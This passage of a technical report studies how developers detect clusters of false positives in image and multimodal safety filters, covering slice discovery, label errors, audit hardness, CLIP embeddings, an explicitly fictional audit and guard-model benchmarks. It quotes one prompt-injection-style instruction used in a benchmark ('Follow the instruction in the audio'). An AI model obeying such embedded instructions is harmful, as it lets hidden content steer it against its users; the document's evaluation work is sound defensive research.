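Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Plumb, who led the development of PlaneSpot, co-wrote the study, so bias probably doesn't explain PlaneSpot's lower score. The score for random errors is surprisingly high, perhaps because people can often guess which objects are hard to see, whatever the algorithm shows them.

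The study found no sign that a slice is more trustworthy when its images clearly belong together. The number of photographs that matched a description had almost no correlation with whether the hypothesis was correct (0.06, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about the algorithms' slices.

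Johnson and colleagues think the algorithms cause this by selecting the failures from a group and leaving out the successes. Plumb and colleagues illustrated the same problem with zebras.

People also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices, such as one that everyone described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three gave different descriptions. A developer could therefore ask several people to describe a cluster independently and then test every description. Johnson and colleagues also suggest showing people counter-evidence, which for a filter would be images that fit the description but passed the filter.

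This was a small study of missed objects rather than false positives, so its percentages may not apply to filters, but developers still have the same reason to check descriptions on other images.

The check can go wrong if it relies on a program to identify the images that fit the description. Suppose a filter flags 20% of harmless food pictures and 1% of other harmless pictures, and only 60% of the harmless pictures that CLIP labels "food" show food. The measured FPR for "food" is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1% = 12.4%, well below the true rate of 20%.

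Gannamaneni and colleagues give a formula for undoing this. Let *m* be the measured error rate among images with the label and *n* the rate among those without it. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of the two groups that CLIP labelled correctly. The corrected rate is

(*m* · *b* − *n* · (1 − *a*)) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

If 99% of the pictures without the "food" label contain no food, *n* is 1.19%, and the formula returns the true 20%. A developer can estimate *a* and *b* by checking a sample by hand. But the formula assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's mistakes, and Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. The assumption is especially doubtful if the filter also uses CLIP, because the same unusual pictures might cause mistakes in both the labels and the filter.

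### Wrong reference labels

A reference judge who calls a few violations harmless can create a false-positive cluster out of nothing. Suppose the filter catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images everywhere. The judge has called all 1,000 swimwear pictures in a slice harmless, but some of them break the policy:

| Pictures that really break the policy | Apparent FPR of the slice | Share of "false positives" that are correct flags |
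|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 49% |
| 3% | 3.8% | 75% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 83% |

With 3% of the labels wrong, the slice's apparent FPR is nearly four times the true one. No statistical test will detect this error, because the filter really does flag these pictures more often. New pictures won't help either if the same judge labels them.

Wrong labels are more common among a model's apparent errors than in the dataset as a whole, because a model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled item is marked wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people have relabelled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among photographs where one standard network disagreed with the original label, and 61% among those where all 66 tested networks disagreed with it.

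The same thing probably happens with safety labels, although the figures will differ. Guo's results suggest that if a developer tried to confirm false positives by checking whether several other filters flag the same images, this would select for images that really break the policy.

Developers of guard models have found wrong labels in safety benchmarks too. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that some of its guard's apparent false positives were requests about covert poisoning or planned theft, which the benchmarks had labelled safe. Others were real mistakes, triggered by words such as "punish" in harmless contexts. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people reviewed content that the guard had flagged but the benchmark had labelled safe, and changed a label only if all three agreed with the guard's reasoning. The paper reports "flip rates" of 14.67% for the BeaverTails benchmark and 14.44% for ToxicChat.

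These teams have an interest in finding that the benchmark, not their guard, was wrong. CourtGuard's reviewers also assessed the guard's reasoning, which may have swayed them. Reviewing only the disputed flags can lower the measured FPR but never raise it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) also attributes most of its guard's apparent misses to wrong labels, so the same problem affects the measured rate of misses.

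A fairer check is to mix the flagged images from a cluster with some that the filter passed, hide the filter's verdicts, and have people judge them all by the written policy. This need not take long, since in the example with 3% wrong labels the filter flags only about 38 of the 1,000 images. Reviewers would find that about 28 of those break the policy, and the apparent cluster would disappear.

Sometimes the policy doesn't settle whether a flagged item is a violation. *Safety-Flag* (2026), which tests moderation models on seven safety benchmarks, keeps each benchmark's notion of unsafe content instead of merging them into one policy. A developer has to work with a single policy but can still show how much the FPR depends on the unclear cases. Suppose a filter flags 60 of 200 pictures of classical nudes, and everyone agrees that the other 140 are harmless. Reviewers judge 20 of the flagged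 pictures harmless and 10 violations, and disagree about the other 30. The FPR is 50/190 = 26% if the disputed pictures are harmless and 20/160 = 12.5% if they are violations. Either figure is high enough to call this a cluster. If the lower figure had been close to the filter's overall FPR, the developer would need to clarify the policy before retraining the filter.

### Why finding nothing proves little

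Checking a group that a developer has already found is fairly easy, but showing that no such group exists is much harder, as Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) explain in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In one of their examples, adapted here to filters, a filter is tested on equal numbers of harmless pictures of women indoors, women outdoors, men indoors and men outdoors. It flags every picture of women indoors and men outdoors, but no others. Its FPR is 50% for women, men, indoor pictures and outdoor pictures, so an audit of one attribute at a time would find no difference.

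Kearns and colleagues therefore define fairness over a whole class of groups, such as every combination of certain attributes. For a group *g*, let α be the share of all items that are harmless and belong to *g*, and let β be the gap between the group's FPR and the overall FPR. A classifier satisfies "false positive subgroup fairness" at level γ if

α · β ≤ γ for every group *g* in the class.

Multiplying by α gives small groups less weight, because their error rates are harder to estimate. In the worked example at the start, the portraits made up about 0.2% of all images and had an FPR 29 points above the overall rate, so α · β is about 0.0006. A group containing half of all images would reach the same value with a gap of 0.12 points. A developer who cares about small groups needs a very small γ and much more data.

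The number of groups is the main difficulty. With 30 yes-or-no attributes, a developer can define more than a billion groups by choosing which attributes members must have. Kearns and colleagues show that the amount of data needed grows only modestly with the number of attributes. But they also show that the computation can become infeasible, because the audit is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a problem known to be hard.

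In agnostic learning, an algorithm looks for a simple rule that predicts labels as well as possible, even though no simple rule may predict them perfectly. In weak agnostic learning, if some simple rule predicts the labels clearly better than random guessing, the algorithm only has to find one that also beats guessing, even if by a smaller margin.

Finding a group of harmless images with an unusual FPR is essentially the same task as finding a rule that predicts the filter's verdict on harmless images from their attributes. If the filter flags harmless pictures of women indoors unusually often, knowing that a harmless picture shows a woman indoors helps to predict whether it will be flagged. Conversely, a rule that predicts flags on harmless images better than chance picks out a group with an unusual FPR.

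*Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) shows how difficult that task can be. Even when one combination of attributes correctly predicts 99% of the verdicts, finding a weighted score of the attributes that correctly predicts 51% of them is NP-hard. No known efficient algorithm can do it in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

These results concern the worst case. The formal equivalence also covers classifiers that flag half of all harmless items, which no usable filter does. Real data might be easier to audit, but the known exceptions are narrow. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, found an efficient approximate method for attributes that follow a bell curve and groups formed by cutting the population in half through its centre. For cuts elsewhere, they showed that no efficient algorithm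 can guarantee a useful audit, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, showed that even central cuts become intractable if the audit must detect ever smaller differences as the number of attributes grows. The method for central cuts also doesn't fit a false-positive cluster that makes up 0.2% of traffic, because each group it considers contains half the population.

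In practice, Kearns and colleagues use ordinary machine learning, which often works well on problems that are hard in the worst case. They tested this on a classifier that predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high crime rates. An "auditor" used linear regression to look for groups defined by 18 mostly race-related attributes that had an unusual FPR. Each time it found one, the training procedure penalised the classifier for that group. The resulting classifiers ranged from one with a 12% error rate and an unfairness (α · β) of 0.025 to one with a 21% error rate and no unfairness that the auditor could find.

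A filter's developer can use the auditor without the retraining. The developer trains a simple model to predict which harmless images the filter flags, picks the group with the highest predicted rate, and measures that group's FPR on new images. If the rate is still high, the cluster is real, however the model found it. If the model finds nothing, it may have missed a cluster. Hsu and colleagues point out that such heuristics offer no guarantee, even in principle.

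The developer can get a firmer result by checking fewer groups. Thirty attributes give 4,525 combinations of up to three, and a computer can test them all. With enough images in each group and a correction for the number of tests, the developer could rule out a large false-positive cluster among those combinations. The audit would still miss a cluster that depended on four attributes, or on an attribute that nobody had listed.

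## Which method finds clothing colour, skin tone or art style?

Clustering can reveal clothing colour, skin tone or art style only if the embeddings or captions record it strongly enough to affect which images are grouped together.

Researchers usually use a linear probe to test whether an embedding records an attribute. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. It can detect an attribute that clustering would miss. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), simple classifiers could predict patients' sensitive attributes from the embeddings, although plots of the same embeddings showed no clear groups.

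A filter can behave like a probe. The simplest CLIP-based filters also use a weighted sum, *w* · *e*, where *e* is the image's embedding and *w* holds the weights learned in training. If recolouring a top changes the embedding from *e* to *e*′, the score changes by

*w* · (*e*′ − *e*).

This change can be large even when *e* and *e*′ are close together, if the filter puts heavy weights on the numbers that differ. Ordinary clustering gives those numbers no extra weight, so it could scatter people in beige tops across dozens of clusters even though the filter flags a third of those people.

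### Clothing colour

Colour seems to have a fairly small effect on distances in CLIP. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) compared paintings with greyscale copies and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.90. Random crops 40% as wide as a painting's shorter side had a similarity of only 0.77 to 0.82 to the whole painting. For embeddings of length one, the distance is √(2 − 2 cos), so removing the colour moved a painting by about 0.45, while cropping moved it by 0.60 to 0.68.

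Most of these paintings were mainly brown or grey, so colourful photographs might move further. But a top fills only part of a portrait, and recolouring it should usually matter less than changing the setting or pose. Ordinary CLIP clustering is therefore unlikely to group people in beige tops together.

The embedding does contain information about colour, though. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), probes were more than 80% accurate at spotting an object with an unusual combination of colour and shape among up to 35 objects. So CLIP can link a colour to a particular object, which a filter would need to do to tell a beige top from beige sand.

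*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) tested DINOv2, a self-supervised model, meaning one trained on images without captions or labels. Probes predicted the typical colour of 708 kinds of object from ten options. They were right for 71% to 81% of the objects in colour pictures and 46% to 52% in greyscale, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The greyscale result shows that the model also records the usual colour of objects such as bananas. Jumpers have no usual colour, so a probe for clothing colour couldn't use that information.

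Matching colours to words is much less reliable. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) had CLIP complete the sentence "The color of the object is..." for pictures of simple shapes. It was right for 93% of coloured shapes on white, grey or black backgrounds, but for fewer than 0.2% of white, grey or black shapes on coloured backgrounds, where it nearly always named the background colour instead. A search for "person in a white top" could fail in the same way if the person is in front of a blue sea.

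Printed words can also mislead CLIP. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used images of colour names written in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue. In 87 of 90 cases, the image embedding was closer to the colour the word named than to the ink colour.

Captions can leave out colour. In *What Is a Good Caption?*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) checked whether captions mentioned details such as an object's colour and the picture's style, and whether they got them right. They also measured how often a model "knows but cannot tell", meaning that it answers a direct question correctly but omits the same fact from its caption, and they report a significant gap. A developer who wants to cluster by clothing colour should therefore ask the model directly about the colour in every image. The developer has to suspect that clothing matters,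 but doesn't have to guess which colour.

If a developer suspects that a clothing colour triggers the filter, the best test is to edit that colour, which is the easiest of the three attributes to change alone. Converting the portraits to greyscale is an even easier first check. If the filter then flags far fewer of them, colour probably matters, though it could be the colour of the skin or background. The check can also mislead, because greyscale portraits look like old photographs, and that might affect the filter's results.

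### Skin tone

People often disagree about skin tone, so even a perfect method couldn't produce a clean group for each tone. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) presents 42,313 pictures of 3,564 people, labelled on the ten-tone Monk scale. In a check on 1,000 of these people, annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time, although they were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. Lighting is a large part of the problem. Matias and colleagues note that intense light can make the darkest tone look like the third lightest.

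After training on these labels, DINOv2 identified skin tone with a balanced accuracy of 37% and the team's own model reached 45%, compared with 10% for chance. Unlike these models, a clustering algorithm has no labels to learn from. No published study appears to have tested whether ordinary image embeddings cluster by skin tone, but lighting, pose and setting would probably affect the clusters more.

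Wrongly flagged portraits with a uniform skin tone could also cluster together because they come from one photo shoot. Matias and colleagues' model scored 90.5% when photographs of the same person appeared in both training and test data, but only 35.6% on people who were not in the training data. It had apparently learned to recognise individuals or the places where they were photographed. The developer should therefore count the people in a cluster as well as the pictures.

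Model-written descriptions are no more dependable. Lu (2025), in *TrueSkin*, asked five openly available multimodal models to describe a person's skin tone in one word. Their answers matched the human label, one of six tones, in 40% to 49% of cases and tended to be too light. About three quarters of the pictures in Lu's collection are AI-generated, so the figures for real photographs may differ.

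Some models also omit skin tone when not asked about it. *VisBias* (2025) lists the words that most distinguished models' descriptions of Black people from their descriptions of white men. Some models' lists include "african", "dark" or "skin", but others contain only words such as "tattoos", "apron" and "courtroom". If a filter wrongly flagged pictures of Black people, clustering descriptions like these might lead the developer to attribute the errors to tattoos.

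The most practical way to find a skin-tone disparity is to choose the groups in advance. The developer can have people label the pictures, merge the ten tones into three or four broader groups, and compare pictures with similar clothing, lighting and settings. This method can't discover unexpected attributes, but skin tone is an obvious attribute to check.

Working out whether skin tone causes the difference is harder, because image generators tend to link skin tone to other things in the picture. When Lu asked the image generator FLUX.1-dev for people with pale skin, only 24.5% of the pictures showed it, but 82.5% did when the prompt mentioned things like snow or night-time. Asking for braided hair tended to make the skin darker. An edit that moves someone from a beach to a snowy street might therefore also lighten their skin.

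*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of this problem by using synthetic faces whose age, gender, race, expression, lighting and pose varied independently. It studied CLIP's associations with faces, but a filter's developer could use the same design to separate the effects of lighting from those of the face. However, like the FOCUS pictures, these faces vary by race and not by skin tone alone. Checking skin tone automatically is also difficult, because *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that estimates of skin tone in generated images were very sensitive to lighting and shading.

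### Art style

Style affects which images are close neighbours, but it doesn't divide a collection into clearly separate groups. Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, took 320 paintings from four art movements and assigned each one the most common movement among its five nearest neighbours in CLIP. This was correct for 87% of the paintings, but the average silhouette score was only 0.07, where 1 means tight, separate groups and 0 means overlapping groups.

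Search should therefore work better than clustering here. A developer who starts from one wrongly flagged Cubist painting could probably find others among its neighbours, even if a clustering algorithm never produced a Cubist group.

Some of those paintings may be neighbours more because they share an artist than because they share a style. When Ashton excluded other works by the same painter, accuracy fell to 77% overall, and from 71% to 51% for Surrealism. On a generative AI service, one user who often reuses the same prompt could create a similar effect. Ashton also didn't match the paintings by subject, so some of the apparent grouping by style may reflect what the paintings show.

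Ma, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *SCFlow*, dealt with the subject problem by rendering 10,000 pictures in each of 51 styles. They clustered the results with k-means and measured how well the clusters matched the true labels, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

| Embedding | Match with style | Match with subject |
|---|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 0.40–0.58 | 0.37–0.54 |
| CSD, trained to recognise style | 0.69–0.82 | 0.19–0.33 |

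CLIP embeddings reflect style and subject about equally, while CSD embeddings mostly reflect style. A developer who suspects that style matters but doesn't know which style can switch to an embedding like CSD and run the same clustering algorithm. *Stylebreeder* (2024) used this combination to sort user-generated images into 10,000 style groups, so the approach is practical for large collections.

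A person should then name the groups. According to *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), CLIP's matching of paintings to phrases such as "an artwork in [style] style" isn't good enough for subtle distinctions. As with colour, the image embedding holds more information about style than text matching can retrieve. In *Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification* (2026), a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image features recognised styles better than the other methods tested.

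Even a person may misread what the images in a cluster have in common. Asperti found that human and AI-generated paintings largely separate in CLIP's embedding space, even though CLIP wasn't trained to tell them apart. Nearly invisible pixel changes could also move a painting a long way in the direction that separates the two groups. A cluster of wrongly flagged "oil paintings" might therefore be grouped together because the images are AI-generated. A developer can check this by calculating the false-positive rate separately for uploaded and generated paintings.

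Redrawing a picture in a certain style can show whether the style triggers the filter, but not whether the brushwork, colours or blurred edges are responsible, because these all change together. To compare styles, a developer could follow Ma and colleagues and render the same harmless pictures in many styles, then have a person check each version before comparing the false-positive rates.

### The methods side by side

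| Method | What it needs | What it can find without a guess | Does it show the cause? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing labelled groups | Harmless images with attribute labels, and the filter's verdicts | Nothing beyond the labelled attributes | Only if the groups match in everything else | Blames skin tone for a difference in gender or setting |
| Slice discovery | Images with reference verdicts, and the filter's verdicts. Some versions need scores or internal data | Groups that the embedding separates | Rarely | Misses attributes that barely affect distances |
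| Clustering traffic | Many items, the filter's verdicts and a judge | Common topics and scenes | No | Names the scene and misses the detail that triggered the filter |
| Searching or generating | A starting description or image, a large collection or a generator, the filter's verdicts and a judge. Optimised queries need gradients | Unexpected images related to the starting point | No | Collects real violations that the judge missed |
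| Editing | Harmless images, an editor, a suspected attribute and the filter's verdicts. Scores help | Little, unless an algorithm searches for changes that flip the verdict | Yes, for the change actually made | The editor changes something else too |

Slice discovery is rated "rarely" because most of these methods use a separate model to describe each slice, and Konforti and colleagues point out that such descriptions can only approximate the cause. CB-SLICE does not use a separate model for this.

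### An invented audit from start to finish

This audit and its numbers are fictional. A company's policy forbids nudity but allows swimwear. Its developer has 20,000 harmless images, and the filter flags 200 of them (1%).

The developer clusters the images by their CLIP embeddings. The filter flags 20 of the 200 images in one cluster, an FPR of 10%, and a language model names the cluster "beach portraits". If the developer stopped here, they would conclude that the filter tends to wrongly flag beach scenes and would add harmless beach pictures to its training data.

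Next, the developer searches a web collection for similar pictures. Reviewers judge each one by the written policy, and the developer keeps every harmless one, whether or not the filter flags it. This leaves 1,000 beach portraits. The filter flags 84 of the 300 that show people in beige tops (28%) and 21 of the other 700 (3%). But 70% of the people in beige have bare shoulders, compared with 40% of the others. A developer who stopped here might conclude that bare skin causes the false positives and make the filter less sensitive to it, which could let more nudity through.

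To separate these explanations, the developer edits all 300 portraits of people in beige:

| Version | Flagged | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 84 | 28% |
| Slightly different beige (placebo) | 81 | 27% |
| Beige top, street instead of beach | 78 | 26% |
| Blue top | 18 | 6% |
| Blue top with longer sleeves | 15 | 5% |

Compared with the placebo, changing the top to blue removes 63 flags, while replacing the beach removes three. The portraits with blue tops still show bare shoulders, and covering them removes only three more flags, so bare shoulders alone rarely trigger the filter. The developer tests longer sleeves only in blue because the filter may mistake beige sleeves for skin.

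Beige tops cause most of the false positives in these 300 portraits, and the edited street scenes suggest that the problem isn't limited to beaches. But the search favoured pictures that resembled known failures, so the 28% could be well above the rate in ordinary traffic.

The developer therefore collects 800 new harmless portraits from later traffic, half of them showing people in beige tops. Only 40 of those 400 are beach pictures. The filter flags 88 of the portraits with beige tops (22%) and 8 of the others (2%), a difference of 20 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of about 16 to 24. This confirms a false-positive cluster of people in beige tops.

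The clustering pointed to beaches because beige tops were common there. At the rates in the new sample, a group of portraits in which 30% of people wear beige tops would have an FPR of 8%. In a group of office portraits where only 4% wear them, the FPR would be about 3%, so the developer would have been much less likely to notice the problem there.

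## Do the methods scale to frontier multimodal models?

The invented audit started with 20,000 images and tested a single image filter. A large AI service may handle millions of requests a day, and its guardrail may have to judge text, pictures, sound and video together. Handling the extra volume is mainly a matter of money, but the extra complexity is harder to deal with because a false-positive cluster can depend on a combination of inputs, and several layers can contribute to it.

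### Which steps can run on all traffic?

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio, Anthropic's tool for clustering chats, costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices. Summaries account for $45.00 of this, because a model has to read every conversation. Naming the clusters costs $3.75, and arranging them in a hierarchy costs $0.06. The estimate covers one summary per conversation, so adding a second question, such as how concerning the conversation is, could nearly double the total if the model had to read everything again.

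Clio works on text, so these prices are only a rough guide for images. *SingGuard* reports that a guard model's verdict takes an average of 0.43 seconds per item in a fast mode, which answers directly, and 7.28 seconds in a slow mode, which first checks the rules one by one. Making edited images takes far longer. *SafetyPairs* used four A100 processors for about three days to make 1,510 pairs, or about 11 minutes of processor time per pair.

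The table applies these figures to the service in the first worked example, which handles 10 million images a day and flags 147,000 of them. It assumes that an image costs as much to summarise as a conversation and that a processor handles one image at a time. The times are in processor-hours.

| Step | All 10 million images | The 147,000 flagged images | A cluster of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
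| Summarise and cluster | $4,881 | $72 | $0.49 |
| Fast verdict from a second guard | 1,194 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Slow verdict from a second guard | 20,222 | 297 | 2 |
| One edited copy of each image | 1.9 million | 28,000 | 191 |

A company of this size could cluster all its traffic and get a fast second verdict on every image with about 50 processors. Slow verdicts make more sense for the flagged images. Editing every image would take about 79,000 processors, so a developer would have to edit only images in clusters that already look suspicious. Simple edits should take less compute than the table's estimate, because the *SafetyPairs* pipeline made up to 12 attempts per image.

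Running several classifiers on millions of images is already practical. *No Safe Dose* (2026), which studies how unsafe training data affects image generators, ran four on the same 7.94 million images. LlavaGuard flagged 1.2% of them, ShieldGemma 1.7%, the Stable Diffusion filter 2.4% and Llama Guard 3 12.8%. About 16% of the images were flagged by at least one of the four.

These differences make it risky to use one classifier to judge another. If Llama Guard 3 were the filter and LlavaGuard the judge, about 980,000 flags would look like false positives. Nobody could read them all, so a developer would have to cluster them and have people check samples.

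Human judgement is likely to remain the most expensive part. By the earlier estimate, a developer would need about 167,000 harmless images to collect 100 wrongly flagged portraits from a slice making up 0.2% of traffic. Summarising and clustering that many images would cost about $82, but a person spending ten seconds on each would need 464 hours to confirm they were harmless.

### Harmless inputs that look harmful together

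A multimodal guard may pass a picture with one question and flag it with another. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models that can judge several kinds of input. The study took harmless images, recordings and videos from general test sets and replaced the original questions with instructions common in attempts to trick AI models, such as "Follow the instruction in the audio." Both the instructions and their combinations with the media are harmless.

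The table shows the false-positive rates of four of the models, in per cent. The figures for ordinary questions are converted from accuracy.

| Model | Image, ordinary question | Image, suspicious wording | Audio, ordinary question | Audio, suspicious wording | Video, ordinary question | Video, suspicious wording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 37 | 3 | 15 | 14 | 59 |
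| MiMo-V2.5 | 1 | 25 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 21 | 74 | 37 | 47 | 47 | 29 |
| OmniGuard-7B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The images, recordings and videos come from the same collections in both conditions, so the wording probably caused most of the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, flagged 2% of the images when they came with ordinary questions and 37% when they came with the suspicious wording. A developer who clustered the images could easily miss this group of false positives, because the images may have nothing in common. Clustering the text would reveal it quickly, since the image test used only eight instructions.

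Wang and colleagues used Gemini as a guard with their own instructions and paired the texts and pictures at random, so the 37% is not an estimate of how often Gemini's products block ordinary users. Some of the random pairs make little sense, such as a request that refers to a phrase at the bottom of a picture that has no phrase there.

OmniGuard-7B hardly reacted to the wording, but in a set of requests where a safe picture and a safe text together express something unsafe, it caught only 8%, while Gemini caught 71%. A guard has to consider how the inputs fit together to catch such requests, and this probably also gives it more opportunities to flag harmless ones.

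Wang and colleagues also replaced harmful inputs with blank ones: a row of "mask" tokens for text, a white image, a silent recording or an empty video. Gemini flagged almost none of these. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model, flagged 87% on average, including 99% of the blank images. It also flagged 93% of the harmless images paired with ordinary questions, so looking for clusters in its errors would be of little use.

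MultiGuard is more worrying because it did well on the ordinary questions. It flagged at most 2% of the harmless images, recordings and videos, but an average of 77% of the blank inputs. A developer who tested it only on ordinary material could conclude that it had almost no false positives. Running a few hundred blank inputs through a guard takes minutes and would expose the problem before a longer search began.

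*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six guards on 428 harmless image–text pairs from MMSafeAware, a public collection. In these pairs, the picture or the text may look unsafe alone, but the combination is harmless, for example because the scene is fictional. The team's own guard, PerceptGuard, flagged the fewest, at 42.5%. The others flagged between 56.1% and 78.3%, with SingGuard's 4-billion-parameter version at 68.2%.

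The collection contains deliberately difficult cases, so these rates are much higher than a guard would produce on ordinary traffic. Some flags might also be correct under a stricter policy that bans certain pictures regardless of the text. Even so, the results suggest that guards often flag a request because of one alarming part without accounting for the rest.

Searching for combinations of picture and text requires much more data than searching for kinds of picture. Suppose a developer sorts 10 million requests into 1,000 groups by picture and, separately, into 1,000 groups by text. Each picture group contains 10,000 requests on average, but each of the million possible pairs of picture and text groups contains only ten. Even if the filter wrongly flagged 30% of the requests in an average pair, that would be only three flags.

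The developer could instead examine only combinations of the 50 picture groups and 50 text groups with the highest flag rates, which leaves 2,500 pairs. But this would miss a cluster in which neither part has an unusual flag rate by itself, as in the earlier example of women indoors and men outdoors. The developer could also have a model summarise each whole request, including what the user wants done with the picture, and cluster the summaries. This keeps the number of groups manageable, although a summary can leave out the detail that triggered the filter.

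### Sound and video

Audio and video add many attributes that a filter could wrongly react to, such as a speaker's accent, background music, a loud bang or the order of events. They also increase the number of possible combinations of two or more input types, which is 11 for text, images, audio and video.

Jiang and colleagues made 550 harmless test cases by removing the harmful parts from multimodal requests. The false-positive rates, in per cent, show that guards can have quite different weak spots:

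| Remaining inputs | Cases | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni-3B | PerceptGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text and image | 75 | 6.7 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| Text and audio | 75 | 6.7 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Text and video | 75 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 16.0 |
| Image and audio | 75 | 5.3 | 44.0 | 12.0 |
| Image and video | 75 | 4.0 | 26.7 | 12.0 |
| Audio and video | 75 | 12.0 | 21.3 | 4.0 |
| Any three | 100 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 5.0 |

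Qwen3-Omni made the most false flags on text with video, and GuardReasoner-Omni made the most on images with audio. One case changes the rate for a modality pair by 1.3 points, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance, but the gap between 9 and 33 false flags for GuardReasoner-Omni is too large to be. Qwen3-Omni flagged 10.2% of these 550 cases but 65.0% of the MMSafeAware pairs, so a guard's overall FPR means little without a description of the test set.

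Reliable reference labels are also harder to get for video. In the same study, three AI models judged 32,592 generated clips with sound, and all three agreed on only 62% of them. Three human experts all agreed on 96%. The experts labeled 76% of the clips harmful by majority vote, while one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled only 38.5% harmful. The experts knew what kind of harm each clip was supposed to contain, which may have made it easier to spot. But if a developer used a judge that missed so much harm, many of a video filter's correct flags would look like false positives.

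A developer could use blank inputs like those in *Omni-UBench* to find out which part of a request triggers a flag. They would replace the inputs with blanks of the same length or size, individually and in combination, and see whether the flag disappears. Four inputs give 16 versions to test, including the original and the one in which everything is blank. At 0.43 seconds each, that would take about seven seconds per request. The method would not work on a guard like MultiGuard, which flags the blanks themselves. Because a blank removes the whole input, the developer would still need smaller edits to find the particular sound or object responsible.

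### When the policy or the guard changes

When a guard takes its policy as input with each request, as SingGuard does, editing the policy can immediately change which of its blocks are false positives. For example, if a company starts to allow medical nudity, every medical picture the guard still blocks for nudity becomes a false positive.

The SingGuard paper tests this with 500 items that are unsafe under the default rules but allowed under the policy in force, and another 500 that are safe under both. The table shows the percentage of items each model failed to call safe, counting unreadable answers as failures.

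| Model | Safe under both policies | Unsafe by default, now allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.6 | 26.2 |
| SingGuard, fast | 10.8 | 32.0 |
| SingGuard, slow | 8.4 | 27.8 |

All three did much worse on the newly allowed items. SingGuard's slow mode was more accurate overall than Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model, because it caught more violations, but it made slightly more mistakes on these harmless items. After relaxing a rule, a developer should therefore first test the material that the old rule banned, where a new cluster is most likely to appear.

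SingGuard also has a hybrid mode, which can hide a different kind of cluster. The guard first calculates how confident it is in its initial answer,

*s* = *p*(answer) / (*p*(safe) + *p*(unsafe)),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gives to that word. If *s* is high enough, the guard stops there. Otherwise, it checks the rules one by one. The average time of 0.67 seconds suggests that fewer than one case in ten gets the full check. If the guard is confidently wrong about portraits in beige tops, those portraits will never reach the more careful stage. A developer can look for this by calculating the FPR separately for verdicts with and without the full check.

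Rechecking known clusters after each change takes a manageable amount of compute. If a company has 50 clusters with 200 test images each and serves 20 customers with different policies, each recheck needs 200,000 verdicts, which would take about 24 processor-hours in SingGuard's fast mode and about 404 in its slow mode. But people would have to review the reference labels for each policy, at least for the items that the rule changes affect.

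Retraining can also move the clusters. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B to act as a guard, and its false-positive rate fell from 12% to zero on harmless images with ordinary questions but rose from 25% to 47% on harmless images with suspicious wording. A developer who retested only the first group would have missed the increase.

### Which layer blocked the request?

A user who gets no picture usually can't tell which layer was responsible, but the company can find out from its logs. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a guard blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the generator's response. The company knows the exact wording of that message, so it can count the guard's blocks and the model's own refusals separately without rerunning anything.

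Total refusal counts can be misleading on their own. In one test, two systems built on the same model refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful requests. The guard produced 99 of the refusals in the first system and none in the second, where they all came from the model itself. The requests were in images and the second guard could read only text, so it flagged none of them, harmful or harmless. An FPR of zero on images can therefore mean that a guard never receives them.

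The same separation would work for false positives, but the first layer to block a request can hide what later layers would have done. Suppose a system blocks 300 of the 1,000 harmless requests in a cluster, with 200 logged as blocked by the guard and 100 as refused by the generator. If the generator would also have refused 80 of the guard's 200, fixing the guard would only reduce the total to 180. The developer can measure this overlap in advance by running every layer on a sample of blocked requests and recording the results without showing them to users.

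Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, identify five places where a guard can check a request to a multimodal chat model:

- before the model receives the text and image
- after the model has encoded each of them
- after it has converted the image into a form that its language model can use
- while the language model is processing them
- after it has produced an answer

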